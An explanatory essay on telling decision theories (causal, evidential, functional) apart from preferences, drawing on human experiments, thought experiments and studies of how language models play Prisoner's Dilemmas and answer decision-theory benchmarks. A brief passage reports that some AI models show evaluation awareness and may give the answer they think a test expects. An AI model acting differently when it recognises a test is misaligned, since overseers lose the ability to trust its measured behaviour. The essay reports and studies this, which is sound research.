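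*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes an attempt to train the way models decide. The researchers first asked models how probable various outcomes were, then changed the utilities and the wording of the decision while keeping the evidence the same. After training, the models made more coherent decisions, and in many cases this carried over to subjects and wordings they hadn't seen. A model can apparently learn a general way of combining probabilities with whatever utilities it receives. But the utilities were given in the problem, so the model did not necessarily have those preferences itself. CDT, EDT and FDT also all require an agent to combine probabilities and utilities coherently.

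## Which experiments separate a way of deciding from a preference?

An experiment can separate a non-causal theory from a fixed preference if it changes what a player can infer from her own choice but keeps the payoffs the same. Experiments on people have found patterns that simple altruism can't explain, but people who haven't thought a problem through might choose in the same way. Several language models cooperate more when they learn that the other player resembles them. A fixed preference can't explain this either, but some of the models cooperate more even when the measure of resemblance is random noise.

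### Predictions for five agents

In the table, the altruist gives other people's payoffs half the weight of her own, the agent with a bonus assigns a value of $1,500 to leaving the thousand, and *homo moralis* has a κ of 1/2. The predictor's reliability is 0.99 except in the third column.

| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Reliability lowered to 0.5 | Both boxes visible and full | Learns that the twin has stayed silent |
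|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish EDT agent | one box | both boxes | both boxes | confesses |
| FDT agent | one box | both boxes | one box | depends on what the twin foresaw |
| Altruistic causal reasoner | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | stays silent |
| Causal reasoner with a bonus | one box | one box | one box | confesses |
| *Homo moralis* | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | stays silent |

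When the predictor is right only half the time, the EDT agent expects $1,000 more from two-boxing, so she switches to it. The FDT agent switches too, because a predictor guessing at chance isn't tracking her decision procedure. The causal reasoner with the bonus still prefers one box by $500, because the bonus doesn't depend on the predictor.

Lowering the predictor's reliability doesn't change the choice of the altruist or *homo moralis*, who take both boxes anyway because no other player is involved. If *homo moralis* treated the prediction as another player's choice, it would take one box in all three versions, because κ is a taste and doesn't fall when the predictor becomes less reliable.

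In the transparent version, the EDT agent takes both boxes because she can already see the million, while the FDT agent still leaves the thousand. The agent with a bonus also leaves it, for the same $500 as before. Transparent boxes therefore separate FDT from EDT, but separating FDT from a bonus also requires lowering the predictor's reliability, because only the FDT agent leaves a visible thousand when the predictor is reliable and takes it when the predictor is unreliable.

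If a prisoner learns that her twin has stayed silent, her own choice is no longer evidence about his, so the EDT agent confesses to save herself a year in prison. The agent with a bonus for leaving money also confesses, because the bonus doesn't apply here. The altruist values silence at −1.5 and confessing at −5, and *homo moralis* values them at −1 and −2.5, so both stay silent.

The FDT agent's choice depends on how her twin made his. If he didn't expect her to hear about his silence, he was solving a different problem from hers, and her response to the news has no bearing on what he did, so she confesses. But if he knew she would hear, and stayed silent because he foresaw that she would too, she stays silent. A policy of confessing would have led him to confess as well, and she would serve five years instead of one.

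### Cooperation that disappears with knowledge

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992) ran a version of the last test in *Thinking through uncertainty*, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which subjects either knew or didn't know the other player's choice. Many subjects competed, which corresponds to confessing, both when they knew the other player had competed and when they knew he had cooperated. But these subjects cooperated when they didn't know what he had done.

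Altruism can't produce this pattern. Let *s* be a prisoner's credence that the other prisoner stays silent, and *w* the weight she gives to his sentence. For a causal reasoner, confessing is better than silence by

*s* × (1 − 9*w*) + (1 − *s*) × (5 − 5*w*) years.

The two brackets are the advantages of confessing when she knows that he stayed silent and when she knows that he confessed. If she confesses in both cases, both brackets are positive, and so is any weighted average of them, so she must also confess when she doesn't know what he did, whatever she expects. The same holds for *homo moralis*, with 1 − 5κ and 5 − 9κ in the brackets. Savage called the general rule the sure-thing principle. Someone who prefers an option both when she knows that an event has happened and when she knows that it hasn't should also prefer it when she doesn't know.

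A moderate altruist who puts a weight of 1/2 on the other prisoner's outcome would stay silent if she knew that he had stayed silent, and confess if she knew that he had confessed. Someone who likes to repay kindness would do the same. But Shafir and Tversky's subjects competed when they knew that the other player had cooperated, which is when these motives should have been strongest.

EDT fits the pattern well. An EDT agent stays silent if she thinks the other prisoner is likely enough to make the same choice as her. Once she knows what he did, she no longer has that reason to stay silent, so she confesses. Magical thinking fits too, since a prisoner who already knows the other's choice can't hope to influence it.

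Another explanation, from Shafir and Tversky, is that people often fail to consider each branch of a decision separately when they don't know which branch they are on. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) suggest that this is because people may have one reason to choose an option if an event happens and a different reason if it doesn't. Until they know which reason applies, they may feel that they have no clear reason at all. For example, a student might book a holiday to celebrate passing an exam, or to console himself for failing it, but hesitate to book before he has his results.

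On this account, the subjects had one reason to compete with a competitor (to avoid being the loser) and another to compete with a cooperator (to take the larger prize). Neither reason came clearly to mind when they didn't know which kind of player they faced. Shafir and Tversky interpret Newcomb's problem in the same way. Someone who would take both boxes if she knew box B was full, and also if she knew it was empty, may still take only box B when she doesn't know.

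They extend the explanation to Wason's selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. This counts in the explanation's favour, because a general difficulty with thinking through possibilities might account for all three results. EDT can't explain mistakes in the selection task, since the task doesn't involve predicting anyone's choice.

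The experiment also doesn't exclude every preference. Cooperating involves trust when you don't know the other person's choice, but if you know he has cooperated, it just means giving up money. A causal reasoner who valued trusting people could therefore cooperate only when she didn't know the other person's choice. If she thought the other prisoner equally likely to stay silent or confess, she would have to value trusting him more than avoiding three years in prison. That is a strong preference, but a much weaker one would be enough in a laboratory, where the stakes are much smaller.

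An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying how similarly the two players reason. An EDT agent should stop cooperating when the probability that both players make the same choice falls far enough. Someone who hasn't thought through the branches has no particular reason to stop. Someone who values trust might also stop if she finds it harder to trust people unlike herself, so the experimenter would have to measure trust separately.

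Other one-boxers may not fit the pattern. The undergraduates in Schwarz's classes who agreed to leave the thousand even when they could see the million chose as FDT recommends, or as someone with a bonus would. Different groups of one-boxers may have different reasons, and averaging across them could hide this.

### Acts that bring good news

Another approach is to look for people who choose an act because it indicates something good that it doesn't cause. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky asked 38 students to put a forearm into circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they were helping with research on athletics. The experimenters led them to believe that how long they could stand the cold was a sign of their health.

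Putting up with the cold for longer doesn't make anyone healthier. If a causal reasoner cares only about his health and comfort, the supposed link between cold tolerance and health gives him no reason to change how long he holds on. It could give an EDT agent a reason, because holding on longer would be evidence of good health.

*Effort denial in self-deception* describes a later experiment in which women changed how much pain they tolerated when this seemed to be evidence about the future quality of their skin, so they were responding to what the act indicated. But their own judgments of how much effort they had made went in the opposite direction to their behavior.

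This could be self-signalling, in which a causal reasoner acts for the pleasure of thinking well of herself. To test for that, an experimenter would have to check whether people still make the effort when they expect to forget it immediately, which is hard to arrange.

The denial of effort is harder to reconcile with EDT. An EDT agent has no need to hide her reasons from herself. If she knows that she is holding on only for the good news, her endurance is little evidence about her skin, for the same reason that the tickle defence works in Newcomb's problem. *Effort denial in self-deception* proposes that people believe partly that they chose their behaviour freely and partly that something outside their conscious control caused it. By shifting belief towards the second explanation, they can change their behaviour and still treat it as evidence.

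Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) make a similar proposal in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, using the difference between intervening and observing. A doctor who reads a thermometer learns about the patient's temperature, but not if she warmed the thermometer herself. They suggest that people sometimes do the equivalent of warming the thermometer and then reading it as though they hadn't. They expected this to happen only when a situation is vague enough to allow both interpretations, and tested the idea in four experiments in which people tracked dots.

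If this is right, the people in these experiments have a false or biased belief about why they acted, and they needn't have an unusual decision rule or desire. Researchers also disagree about how deliberate this self-deception is. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) criticises the common view that people deceive themselves in much the way they deceive others, a view he says has guided the work of Quattrone and Tversky, among others.

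### Estimating moral preferences

In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, the economists van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) had people play social dilemmas in a laboratory to measure their moral preferences. They then estimated which combination of concern for others' payoffs and Kantian morality, as in *homo moralis*, best fitted each person's choices. People differed considerably, but two or three types were enough to describe the whole group well, and every type showed some Kantian concern.

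The types are less certain. In a 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger described two, one combining Kantian morality with a dislike of inequality and the other combining it with spite. Kantian morality appears in both versions of the analysis, which suggests that models without it leave out something about how people choose.

What they miss may not be a preference, since the formula for *homo moralis* also describes a selfish EDT agent. If some subjects were EDT agents, an estimate of κ would measure how likely they thought others were to copy them, and that belief would look just like a moral concern in the data.

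To tell an EDT agent from *homo moralis*, an experimenter would have to ask each subject how likely the other player is to cooperate if she cooperates, and how likely he is to cooperate if she doesn't. An EDT agent with a positive κ would give a higher probability in the first case, while *homo moralis* could give the same probability in both. Asking only how likely the other player is to cooperate isn't enough, because both types of subject might say 60%.

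Even a gap between the two numbers wouldn't prove that someone follows EDT, because a causal reasoner may well think that people tend to choose as she does and still regard this as irrelevant to her decision. The stronger test is whether a person's cooperation rises and falls with the gap when the payoffs stay the same. If it does, her estimated κ isn't behaving like a fixed taste.

### An offer that causal reasoners accept

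*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem that could separate CDT from other theories. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both know this.

If the buyer takes a box, it contains $3 only if the seller was wrong about him. On average, he therefore makes

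0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT recommends buying nothing, as do other theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

A causal reasoner uses his credences about the boxes before taking his own choice into account. Since the seller can have predicted at most one purchase, at least one box must contain money. His credence that the first box is full and his credence that the second is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box seems to him to be worth at least

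0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

He buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty, and regrets his choice.

Most preferences that imitate non-causal theories in other problems don't change the choice here. Every dollar the buyer gains is a dollar the seller loses, so an altruist who gives her payoff a weight *w* multiplies his expected gain by 1 − *w*. He still buys unless he cares about her at least as much as about himself. *Homo moralis* buys because the seller isn't in his position. Daniel, who takes one box in Newcomb's problem out of shame, has no reason to be ashamed of buying a box, so he buys one, while Ruth, who follows EDT, doesn't. The offer therefore separates Daniel from Ruth even if both take one box in Newcomb's problem.

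Some preferences would make a causal reasoner refuse to buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer doesn't mind risk, but a cautious buyer might not pay $1 for an even chance of $3. A proud buyer might refuse to deal with someone who was trying to outwit him. If he thought each box equally likely to be full, he would expect to gain 50 cents by buying one, so refusing would have to be worth more than that to him. If he were certain that the seller expected him to take the first box, he would expect to gain $2 by buying the second, and refusing would have to be worth more than $2.

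Changing the seller's accuracy would expose fixed preferences of this kind. An EDT agent expects to gain 3 × (1 − *a*) − 1 dollars from buying a box when the seller is right with probability *a*, so she buys whenever *a* is below 2/3. At 60% accuracy, she expects to gain 20 cents. The seller's accuracy affects the causal reasoner's calculation only through his credences about what the seller predicted, so pride that made him refuse at 75% would usually make him refuse at 60% as well.

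Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second stage in which the causal reasoner loses money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and, as an outsider would, expects the purchase to lose him an average of 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

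Neither caution nor pride predicts this payment, since a cautious or proud buyer would expect to turn down the boxes for free. Paying is thus better evidence for CDT than refusing the boxes is for EDT. It isn't conclusive, because a gambler who feared temptation might also pay to stay away from a sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the payment depends on the rule the buyer will use on Tuesday. An agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if she knew she would follow CDT the next day.

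This thought experiment doesn't require a superhuman predictor. If the seller is right 60% of the time, she can make money by putting any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the boxes instead of $3. People are often about this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

A buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict. But CDT never recommends tossing a coin over taking the box that looks better, so a causal reasoner might not use one. The seller could also empty the boxes whenever she saw a coin. Tossing one would then cause a loss, and CDT would advise against it.

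### Language models and similar opponents

Experimenters can give a language model a score for how similar it is to the other player, and change only that score. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Each model read a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent, then played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers collected ten answers for each combination of model and score.

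When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected practically every time. With a score, the models differed greatly:

| Models | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0%, always cooperate at 100%, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
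| GPT 5.4 mini | defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates most at 80% (in 70% of answers) and never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | mixes both choices at every score, and cooperates slightly more as the score rises |

The six models in the top row aren't acting on a fixed weight for the other player's payoff, a fixed κ or a fixed bonus for cooperating, because none of these would change with the score. GPT 5.4 mini chooses as a selfish causal reasoner would.

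A preference could still explain the six models' behaviour, because they might care more about players who resemble them, as people often care more about relatives. To investigate, Kundu and colleagues had another model check which of 17 justifications appeared in the reasoning each model wrote before choosing. Maximising their own payoff was an important justification for all six models. The argument that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. This favours something like EDT over altruism, provided the written reasoning reflects what produced the choice.

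Kundu and colleagues also model these choices formally. They suppose that if one player switches from *y* to *x*, the other will make the same switch with probability *b*. In a two-player game, switching is then worth *b* × π(*x*, *x*) + (1 − *b*) × π(*x*, *y*). This is the *homo moralis* formula with the similarity score in place of the degree of morality. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome once *b* is above 1/2. Most of the models tested cooperated every time only at higher scores than that, but they came closer to the formal model when they could reason at greater length.

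Other results fit EDT less well. Kundu and colleagues told some of the models where the score came from, such as a test of scientific knowledge, a set of moral dilemmas or a series of random die rolls. An EDT agent would ignore a score based on dice, because it is no evidence of how the other player will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma largely ignored it, and when the score was 100%, even DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models also cooperated much less when the score measured differences instead of similarities.

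So the models are partly responding to the suggestion of similarity, whether or not it is evidence of anything. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday. Telling a model that its near-copy has already cooperated could show how much of the cooperation depends on evidence. A model that reasons by EDT should then defect, whereas one that cares about similar players should go on cooperating.

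Games in which players do better by choosing differently provide another test. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that some models did better when they knew they were playing against a copy of themselves, but only in games that reward matching. In games that reward different choices, two copies tended to pick the same option. An EDT agent who could choose at random would see that a copy following the same fixed rule would always make the same choice as her, while two copies choosing at random would sometimes choose differently. The improvement in matching games may therefore come from both copies picking the same obvious option, without either reasoning about the correlation.

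The improvement also didn't carry over well to harder games. DeepSeek-R1 14B did well in nearly every type of game with two actions, but in only one type with three. A general non-causal rule should help a model in both, unless the three-action games are too difficult for it.

### What models say about decision theory

Researchers also ask models directly about Newcomb-like problems. The largest set of questions is DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a team at Redwood Research created it, and Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. In DTBench, 407 questions have objectively correct answers and test whether a model can reason about these problems. Another 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box. A model could answer all 407 correctly and still favour either causal or evidential decision theory on the other 130.

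In practice the two kinds of score are related. According to Kundu and colleagues, Oesterheld and others found in 2025 that more capable models gave answers more favourable to EDT, and Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. But in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, one of the benchmark's creators says that EDT and FDT nearly always give the same answer on these questions. The trend could therefore just as well be towards FDT.

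Emery Cooper looked at the 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so following FDT can't explain the disagreement. On two, FDT differs from ordinary EDT because the agent has already received relevant information, for example when it can see both boxes. Of the other two, one was unclear and one mentioned EDT by name.

Cooper left out another 16 questions because the answers depend on more than decision theory. In one, an assistant notices that a programmer's learning algorithm will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The benchmark counts this as a CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think that no warning is required.

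*Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that the model answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. This needn't contradict its other answers. Many people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have never heard of EDT or FDT, and an agent that followed FDT would agree with EDT on most of the questions but still reject it as a theory.

An informal poll in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that the leading models agreed on taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the problem where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Those are FDT's answers, but an EDT agent would also give them if it accepted Eells's argument about the gene and thought that argument failed for the predictor. The poll didn't ask each model many times, and its author suggests that the models may have picked up these answers from people who write about decision theory online.

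Models may also answer differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models show significant rates of evaluation awareness, which they don't always put into words. Newcomb's problem is famous enough that a model could easily identify it and give the answer it thinks is expected.

A model will find it harder to copy its choice from a philosophical debate if the game is described in an unfamiliar way, but its choice can still depend on details of the prompt. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, GPT 5.4 mini was consistent, since it tended to reason that it had no control over the other player and then defected. But Claude Haiku 4.5 generally cooperated at scores of 60% or more when the prompt named a source for the score, and never cooperated, even at 100%, when the prompt didn't. To find out whether a model's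 stated view predicts its choices, researchers would have to give the same model both the questions and the games, and check whether training that changes its answers also changes how it plays.

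## If choices fit several descriptions, is one of them true?

One description may well be true and the others false, but choices alone can't show which. Even if we knew what an agent would do in every situation, many combinations of beliefs, wants and decision rule would fit. Evidence about how the agent produces its choices can rule out some of these combinations. Philosophers disagree about whether one of the remaining combinations must be the true one.

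### Beliefs that do the work of a decision theory

Daniel takes one box because of what he wants, but a causal reasoner like Victor might also do so because of what he believes. Suppose Victor thinks the predictor makes its prediction by simulating him exactly. The simulation sees the same boxes and has the same thoughts, so Victor can't tell whether he is the simulation. If he is, his choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty.

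Let *s* be Victor's credence that he is the simulation. He wants the real Victor to get as much money as possible, whichever of the two he turns out to be. If he is the simulation, taking one box gains the real Victor $1,000,000. If he is the real Victor, taking one box costs him $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

*s* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000, that is, when *s* > 1/1001,

or about 0.001. If he thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500. Victor follows CDT and has no interest in anything but money, yet he takes one box.

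The argument fails if Victor cares only about his own present experience. He then takes both boxes, because one-boxing gains him nothing if he is the simulation, which would only be filling a box for somebody else, and gives up the pleasure of an extra $1,000 if he is real. But he doesn't need to care much about the real chooser for the argument to work. At *s* = 1/2, the simulation only has to value each of the real Victor's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent.

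Victor's one-boxing also depends on how the predictor works. If he learns that the predictor relied on a questionnaire, he has no reason to think he is a simulation, so he takes both boxes. Ruth, who follows EDT, takes one box as long as the questionnaire is reliable. The predictor might instead simulate someone who reasons exactly as Victor does but wants paperclips, and offer that simulation boxes of paperclips. Since Victor wants money, he concludes that he is not the simulation and takes both boxes. An FDT agent would still take one, because it and the simulation use the same decision procedure.

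### When changed beliefs are enough

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this approach extends. They look for beliefs about who and where one is that would let a causal reasoner follow the policy with the highest expected utility before the problem starts, counting everything the policy is evidence for.

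In one of their examples, the predictor is right only 75% of the time. She might toss a coin, fill box B at random if it lands heads, and run a simulation of Victor if it lands tails. Halfers would keep Victor's credence in tails at 1/2 and split it equally between being the real Victor and being the simulation, so his credence that he is the simulation would be 1/4. Thirders would give equal credence to being the real Victor after heads, the real Victor after tails, and the simulation, so it would be 1/3. Both are far above the threshold of 1/1001, so he takes one box.

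For thirders, the match with EDT is exact. A predictor of this kind with reliability *p* runs a simulation with probability 2*p* − 1, so Victor's credences in being the simulation and being real are in the ratio 2*p* − 1 to 1. He takes one box when

(2*p* − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, that is, when *p* > 0.5005,

which is EDT's threshold. (A halfer would need a reliability of about 0.501.) The left-hand side is also the price that a causal reasoner would have to put on leaving the thousand to copy EDT. The same quantity can therefore represent a desire, a belief about who one is, or part of a decision rule.

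Cooper and colleagues then consider agents that randomise their choices, and predictors or twins whose behaviour depends on the probabilities those agents use. They prove that if this dependence is smooth enough (differentiable), some set of beliefs always makes the policy that is best to choose in advance acceptable to a causal reasoner. A policy is acceptable if no act looks better to an agent who expects to follow it. Other policies may also be acceptable in this sense.

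Suppose a prisoner called Dora, in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, thinks she is equally likely to be Dora or her twin, and wants Dora's sentence to be short either way. If she expects both prisoners to stay silent, her own silence adds one year to Dora's sentence if she is Dora and removes nine if she is the twin, so silence shortens it by four years on average. If she expects both to confess, silence adds five years in the first case and removes five in the second, so she has no reason to switch from confessing. Silence and confession are therefore both acceptable, although one leads to a year in prison and the other to five. The same is true for a prisoner who cares equally about both sentences, so the changed belief has the same weakness as altruism. In a more complicated twin problem that Cooper and colleagues work through, three policies are acceptable, including the best and the worst.

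Their results don't extend to every problem in which a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make a predictor's response jump. In some of these problems, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy acceptable. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

Even where the approach works, it can require peculiar beliefs. Suppose the twins wear shoes of different colours, so Dora can see which twin she is. To stay silent on causal grounds, she must still think she might be the other twin. Cooper and colleagues allow for this, because they want the agent to identify with anyone whose behaviour depends on its own. But beliefs normally respond to evidence, and this one persists even when Dora looks at her shoes. It seems more natural to say that she knows who she is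 and has a non-causal decision rule.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about inferring what people want from what they do. They define a policy as what a person does in every situation, and split it into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

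They show that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof takes one line, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. More data would not help, since they assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly.

Here are four ways of splitting Ruth's policy:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the act that would be the best news | Gaining money |
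| Chooses the act that would be the worst news | Losing money |
| Chooses the act with the highest reward | 1 for doing whatever Ruth does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Does whatever Ruth does, ignoring the reward | Nothing |

The second row reverses both parts of the first, and the two reversals cancel out. The third resembles u\*, the utility function that copies EDT's values act by act. All four predict the same behaviour, but they have very different implications for someone who wants to help Ruth. On the first, she would like a gift of $100; on the second, she would like someone to take $100 away; and on the fourth, nothing could make her better or worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. Such differences could be disastrous for these systems.

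The obvious remedy, preferring the simplest split, can't establish whether Ruth likes money or hates it. A split's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Given a program for any split, a few extra lines will work out the policy and build the third or fourth row from it, so those two rows are never much more complex than the simplest split. The second row differs from the first by only two minus signs, so their complexity is nearly the same.

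Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for real people a sensible split is more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to include a lot of detail about human irrationality, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible split was the shortest.

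Ruth is much simpler than a real person. The shortest description of what she would do in every problem may well be EDT's formula plus a liking for money. If so, the shortest programs for the third and fourth rows both contain that formula, inside the reward in one case and inside the planner in the other. Everyone can then agree that something in Ruth carries out EDT's calculation. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call that calculation part of her wants, and comparing the lengths of the programs won't settle it.

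Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they tend to go wrong, and can't get these from watching behaviour. People often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. There may still be a fact about what Ruth wants, because the theorem only covers what an observer can work out from a policy, and a policy leaves out how she arrives at her choices.

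### What representation theorems determine

Representation theorems may seem more encouraging. If someone's preferences obey Savage's axioms, she maximises expected utility on exactly one set of credences and one set of utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. In Jeffrey's theory, however, different credences can fit the same preferences unless there is no limit to how good or bad things can get.

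These results assume the form of the decision rule. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin as though each side had a probability of 1/2. She would make the same bets if she had a credence of 1/4 in each side and a rule that doubled every credence before using it. Savage's theorem doesn't show that this second description is false, because it covers only descriptions that use the ordinary rule. Alan Hájek and other critics have raised this sort of objection to using the theorems as accounts of what credences are.

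We can't use Joyce's theorem, which covers both CDT and EDT, to work out which of the two an agent follows. The theorem starts from the agent's preferences and its judgements about how likely things are on the supposition that it performs each act. We have to know already whether those suppositions are causal or evidential.

Some defenders of FDT claim that it also fits Joyce's theorem, which would make it a third way of supposing an act. But the theorem requires each supposition to produce a coherent set of probabilities, and FDT's suppositions are not yet defined well enough to prove that they do. FDT also ignores what the agent can see in transparent boxes, so it doesn't evaluate acts by her current credences.

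An observer could also watch which information the agent seeks. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, shows that a finite number of comparisons between sources of information can reveal which acts might be best for the agent and the credences at which each is best. If we also know how much better some sources are than others, we can work out the agent's utilities, apart from any payoff that doesn't depend on what it does.

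Whitmeyer assumes an agent who maximises expected utility in the ordinary way and whose acts have no bearing on the facts in question. In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner thinks his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, and this method can't detect that kind of payoff. Ruth doesn't fit the assumptions. She would pay up to $979,000 not to look inside box B, whereas the agents in Whitmeyer's model never pay to avoid information. If we saw her do this, we would know that the model was wrong about her, but not which other model was right.

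### Is there a further fact?

Interpretivists think that what someone believes and wants depends on which interpretation makes the best overall sense of her. In David Lewis's influential version of this view, a good interpretation has to fit everything the person does, and it should give her beliefs that suit her evidence and desires we can understand. On this view, the interpretation that Ruth likes money and treats her choices as evidence is better than one in which she cares about predictors' track records for their own sake.

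But interpreters also assume that people are more or less rational, so they have to decide what rationality is. An interpreter who takes CDT for granted will have to attribute an odd desire or an odd belief to Ruth. One who lets the decision rule vary has to weigh an unusual rule against an unusual desire, and Lewis's approach provides no obvious way to do this. If two interpretations are equally good overall, an interpretivist will say that there is no further fact about which is true.

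It would help to establish what people believe without first assuming how they choose. *Measurement of subjective probability* distinguishes decision-theoretic accounts, on which the numbers that represent beliefs get their meaning from how beliefs and desires together produce choices, from epistemic accounts, on which they get it from relations among the beliefs themselves, such as finding rain more likely than snow. In a chapter about such comparisons, Jason Konek defends a view he calls epistemic interpretivism. If an epistemic account is right, Victor can have a credence of 1/2 in being a simulation whatever he does about the boxes. That would remove one of the three unknowns, but we would still have to separate desires from the decision rule.

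Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek go further and treat degrees of belief as primitive, meaning we shouldn't try to define them in terms of anything else. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything. His choices reveal no preferences, but he may still think it will probably rain.

Bets can also mismeasure belief. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* points out that making a bet can change how likely the agent thinks the outcome is. Suppose someone offers Daniel a ticket that pays $1,000 if he takes both boxes. Before the offer, he is almost certain that he won't. With the ticket, taking both would bring him an extra $2,000 and shame he would pay $1,500 to avoid, so he would do it. The ticket is therefore worth $500 to him, which makes it look as if he had thought there was an even chance that he would take both boxes.

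If belief is primitive, there can be a fact about what Victor believes even when his choices don't reveal it. It is harder to say the same about decision rules. A monk who never prefers anything can have beliefs, but it isn't clear what it would mean for him to follow EDT rather than CDT, since a decision rule is a way of getting from beliefs and desires to choices.

Functionalists think a mental state is a belief or a desire because of its role, which includes both what causes it and what it leads to. Beliefs should respond to evidence, and basic desires mostly shouldn't. Ruth's attraction to one-boxing disappears when she learns that the predictor tosses a coin, so it isn't a basic desire. Dora's belief that she might be her twin doesn't change when she looks at her shoes, which suggests it isn't an ordinary belief.

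Functionalism gives us more to investigate than the other two views, because under it we know which differences to look for. But in some creatures, a single state may play part of the role of a belief and part of the role of a desire. The question of which decision theory these creatures follow might then have no answer, even if we knew everything about how they worked.

### Changing the mechanism

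An experimenter who can change how an agent's world works can learn things that its ordinary behaviour doesn't show. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

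In the main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts choosing left.

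Kenton and colleagues represent such experiments with mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for each event, such as the mouse's choice, and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second variable for each event, called its mechanism, which specifies how the event depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy. An arrow from the mechanism for the cheese's location to the mouse's policy means that the mouse would choose differently if the cheese were usually somewhere else.

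MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use these graphs to define decision theories. Write D for the agent's act, D̃ for its policy, U for its utility and Obs for what it has observed. The notation do(D = d) means that someone sets D to d from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The theories then evaluate an option by

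EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)].

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy influences both the act and the prediction. Under EDT, the agent treats the act as evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction. Under CDT, the agent supposes that the act is set from outside, so the act is no longer evidence about the policy or the prediction. Under FDT, the agent supposes a change in the policy itself, so the act and the prediction change together.

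The formulas also show that FDT differs from CDT in two separate ways. FDT ignores what the agent has observed when evaluating policies, and it uses a "logical" notion of causation, in which changing one's policy also changes a twin's. An agent following a theory with only the first feature takes one box even when it can see the million, but confesses in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, because physically changing one prisoner's policy doesn't change the other's.

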